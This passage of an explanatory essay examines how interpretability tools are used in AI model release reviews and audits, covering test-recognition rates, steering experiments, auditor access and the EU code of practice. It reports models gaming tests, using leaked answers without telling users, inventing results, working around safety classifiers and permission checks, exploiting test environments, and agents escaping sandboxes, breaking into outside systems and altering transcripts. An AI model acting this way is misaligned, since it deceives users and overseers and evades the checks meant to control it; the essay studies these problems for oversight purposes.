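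Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, concluded from this work that simple steering had been more effective than complex methods, according to the summary of his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). A reviewer can get a useful answer without fully understanding how the model works, as long as the question is narrow and the answer shows up in the model's behaviour.

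### How much the internal readings miss

By April 2026, Anthropic was estimating how often a model privately recognised tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was about 29% of the transcripts in its main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that part of the card, breaks the result down by turn, meaning one step of a conversation:

| Signs that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
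|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the internals | 9.4% |
| Clear signs in the internals only | 6.5% |
| In the model's writing only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Clear signs of one kind or the other appeared in 7.6% of turns. Someone who read only the text would have found them in 1.1% of turns, or about one in seven of these cases, so the internal method added a great deal.

The same table allows a rough check of the internal method, because the right answer is known for turns where the model wrote about a test. These were 1.1% of all turns, but the ones where the method clearly detected recognition of a test were only 0.3% of all turns, so it missed nearly three quarters of them. Perhaps it read the activations at the wrong point in the turn. But if it missed unspoken recognition just as often, the true share of such turns would be nearly four times the reported 6.5%. Anthropic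 considered the measured rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behaviour in unusual cases, but the rate is less reassuring if the method misses most cases.

Interpretability researchers also had a formal role in deciding whether staff could use this model in tools that let it act on its own. A team from alignment, interpretability and security first had 24 hours to examine it, and pursued about 12 lines of investigation in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that this review missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered by other means.

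Later results varied from model to model. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internals appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. In another 2026 review, suppressing the model's recognition of tests increased deception more than it had in other recent models. A steering result for one model is therefore poor evidence about the next, and the developer has to repeat the experiment for each model.

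### Findings from internals and from behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the internal analysis in more detail. About four of its more than 200 pages cover the model's internals.

The investigator was a Claude model with a natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes activations in sentences. It read transcripts and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed. Some of the card's main findings, by source, were:

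| Finding about Mythos 5.1 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It used leaked answers to coding tasks without telling the user 70.1% of the time | Behavioural test |
| It was more willing than recent Claude models to assert falsehoods when instructed to | Behavioural test, along with its written reasoning |
| It sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of completions | Monitoring of use inside Anthropic |
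| It exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it | An outside partner's test |
| It treated a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise | Internals |
| It represented some of its own claims as invented | Internals |
| It sometimes seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about it | Internals |

In the emotional-support case, the tool gave reviewers more reason to ask whether a real user would get the same good advice as the simulated one. Over many simulated months, the user had become heavily dependent on the model, which kept directing the user back to friends, family and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief mention that the scenario might be a test, which gives the descriptions some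 support.

The evidence of invention is harder to judge. The model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no way to run code, so anyone who knew this could tell the report was false. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that the model was knowingly inventing the result rather than making an honest mistake, and the two problems might need different training to fix. But the transcript shows that no code ran, so the descriptions may reflect that context rather than the model representing its own claim as false.

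Anthropic mostly applied the tool to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the analysis helped explain suspicious behaviour but was not a search for faults the behavioural tests had missed. All the activations came from an early version of the model. The card lists ten patterns but not how often each occurred. It also reports no such analysis of ordinary transcripts, which would have shown how often the tool finds something alarming in harmless conversations.

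### The November 2026 card

Anthropic released the next version on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to its card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored signs that the model recognised it was being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this recognition to a specific choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

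These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that criticises how Anthropic reported them. The judge only inferred from the readings that the model behaved differently in 43% of the transcripts because it recognised a test. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

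Recognising a test may make a model behave better or worse. The September card includes cases in which the model recognised a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes a similar finding by DeepMind's interpretability team, that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario, and took more unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a capability challenge. A high rate of test recognition can therefore make a model look worse in tests than it would be in use.

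*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simple outside experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. It placed models in a programming environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

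A made-up calculation shows why a reviewer needs both kinds of number. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and that it recognises a share s of the tests. The measured rate is then

measured rate = 7% × s + 34% × (1 − s)

If s, the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, is 43%, the measured cheating rate is 22%. If the next model recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 10%, even though its conduct in real use has not improved. Readings of the model's internals can help estimate s, and editing the prompt or steering the model can help estimate the cheating rates with and without recognition. Anthropic's 43% is not quite s, because it counts only cases where recognition seemed to shape a choice.

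### Whether internals affected a release

In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The findings from Mythos 5.1's internals did not change the rating. Anthropic wrote that they were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated a significant concern about misalignment.

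The rating for Mythos 5.2 was still "low", although the model's score for test recognition had risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating but criticised how Anthropic reaches such judgments. Mowshowitz asks what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological risks, and the same could be asked about the 43%. If no figure would have delayed the release, the measurement informed the public but was not a test the model could fail. A developer could fix this by committing in advance to run further tests, with recognition suppressed, if the figure exceeds a set limit.

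Examining a model's internals may also matter earlier in development, when outsiders can't see it being done. A developer that finds a fault in an early version this way can change the training data, and the final model card may record only that the fault is gone.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic once had larger hopes for interpretability. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The long-term plan was to break a network down into understandable components and describe how they work together.

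In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, mainly detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of misbehaviour that has already happened. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

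DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress. The paper's motivating example was the steering of Sonnet 4.5.

A law that made a full explanation of a model a condition of sale would keep every frontier model off the market for the foreseeable future, because two of the best-equipped teams in the field have stopped treating such an explanation as their main goal. Developers could already comply with a rule that required a particular experiment on a model's internals, such as suppressing its recognition of tests.

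### The case for and against relying on these tools

Lindsey argues for using interpretability tools mainly because the alternatives are getting worse. Reviewers mostly read what a model writes, including its reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A review based on text could therefore become less informative even if its results look the same.

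Interpretability tools are also useful for investigating incidents, because people want to know what led a model to attack a real system, and the model's own account may be incomplete. Investigators, like other auditors, have time to test a suspicion, whereas a monitor has to decide within seconds whether to stop the model. For example, during the pre-release review of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check their tool's descriptions.

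By contrast, Nanda argued in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide high confidence that an advanced model is safe. One difficulty is that a clean result may only mean that the tool missed something, as in the auditing exercises. Nanda would still use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

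*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warned that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents doing long tasks in complicated environments. Many methods worked best on small models and short texts. A modern agent may produce hundreds of pages in one task, so a reviewer has to choose which activations to examine.

Both sides accept that the tools can be useful but are not reliable enough to use alone. They disagree mostly about how quickly the tools will improve and whether improvements will keep pace with the models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors include both Lindsey and Nanda, lists monitoring and auditing among the uses that still need research.

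In a release review, as in other audits, a worrying finding from interpretability tools is a reason to run more tests. Until the developer publishes how often a tool misses known cases, a reassuring finding from it means little. The developer could measure this with little effort using transcripts in which the model openly says it suspects a test, as in the table for Mythos Preview.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

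OpenAI's public safety evidence relies more on its models' written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its report that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 51-page report for any use of interpretability and found none.

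The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. An acquisition might give OpenAI more ways to look inside its models, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI uses interpretability results when deciding whether to release them.

DeepMind has published more about how interpretability researchers choose problems, and its work on Gemini is directly relevant to interpreting safety tests. If a model can behave worse because it treats a scenario as a game, a bad result also needs investigating before anyone takes it as evidence about real use. In a release review, however, someone must also decide what such a research finding means for a product with a launch date.

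An outsider can't easily compare the three companies on this evidence. Anthropic describes more internal findings, which may mean that its models have more unspoken problems, that its tools detect more of them, or only that it publishes more. Even Anthropic's scores are hard to compare over time if the tool or the judge model changes between cards.

### What outside auditors can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors greater access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that auditors who can only submit prompts will miss failures that their prompts don't trigger, and learn little about what causes the failures they find. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, look for suspicious internal representations, and retrain the model slightly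 to see whether its refusals hide dangerous abilities. With outside-the-box access, to material such as training data and the developer's own test results, an auditor can work out where to look.

Interpretability is only one part of this argument. The best questioning tools in AuditBench, for instance, did not read the model's internals but still required more access than a normal chat service provides. An auditor who gets a version of the model without safety training can learn a lot about its abilities without looking at its activations.

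Developers object that giving an auditor a copy of the parameters creates another place to steal them from, and that a stolen model can't be recalled. They also object that training methods and data are trade secrets, and that an auditor may also work for competitors. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need to take anything away, because a developer can let them run white-box tools through a controlled interface or work in a secure room on site, with contracts like those that bind financial auditors. These measures reduce the risk, but an interface that allows enough queries about gradients or activations can still leak information about the model.

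The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. Few people outside the large developers have worked with models of this size, and natural language autoencoders are so expensive to train that an outside auditor will usually have to use the developer's own. The auditor could still make the test more independent by choosing the transcripts and including some for which it already knows the right answer, without telling the developer which ones.

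In 2026, auditors had much more access to records than to internals:

| Review | Access that outsiders had |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's July incident | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, but could not query the main model |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents | An agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
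| Anthropic's reviews before release | Outside evaluators test different versions of a model, including some without harmlessness training |

According to Henry, the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report on the OpenAI incident. The investigators had to rely largely on what the agents had written, and METR found that the agents had successfully made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI told METR that the main model was no longer available even to its own researchers, so nobody could rerun it with a changed prompt, let alone steer it. To make it possible to investigate a serious incident, a developer therefore has to preserve the model as well as the logs.

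Anthropic writes that input from outside evaluators contributes to its launch decisions. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. The outside partner that saw Mythos 5.1 exploit its test environment discovered this from the model's behaviour alone.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic lists it among the rules that its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

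Developers who sign the safety and security chapter agree to assess a model's systemic risks before releasing it and to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the release. Their evaluations should be rigorous enough to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms or deceives its testers. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its activations, gradients and other raw outputs where appropriate. They should also have enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases.

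The code also asks for independent external evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while so few people have the necessary skills.

The code therefore comes closer to Casper and colleagues' position than to a strong explainability requirement. It mentions access to internals but doesn't require a developer to explain the model's decisions or use any particular interpretability method. Because of the words "as appropriate", a developer can argue that outsiders need only prompts and outputs. An evaluator who disagrees would have a stronger case if they named a question that prompts can't settle, such as whether the model still behaves well when its recognition of tests is suppressed, and asked for the access needed to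 run that experiment.
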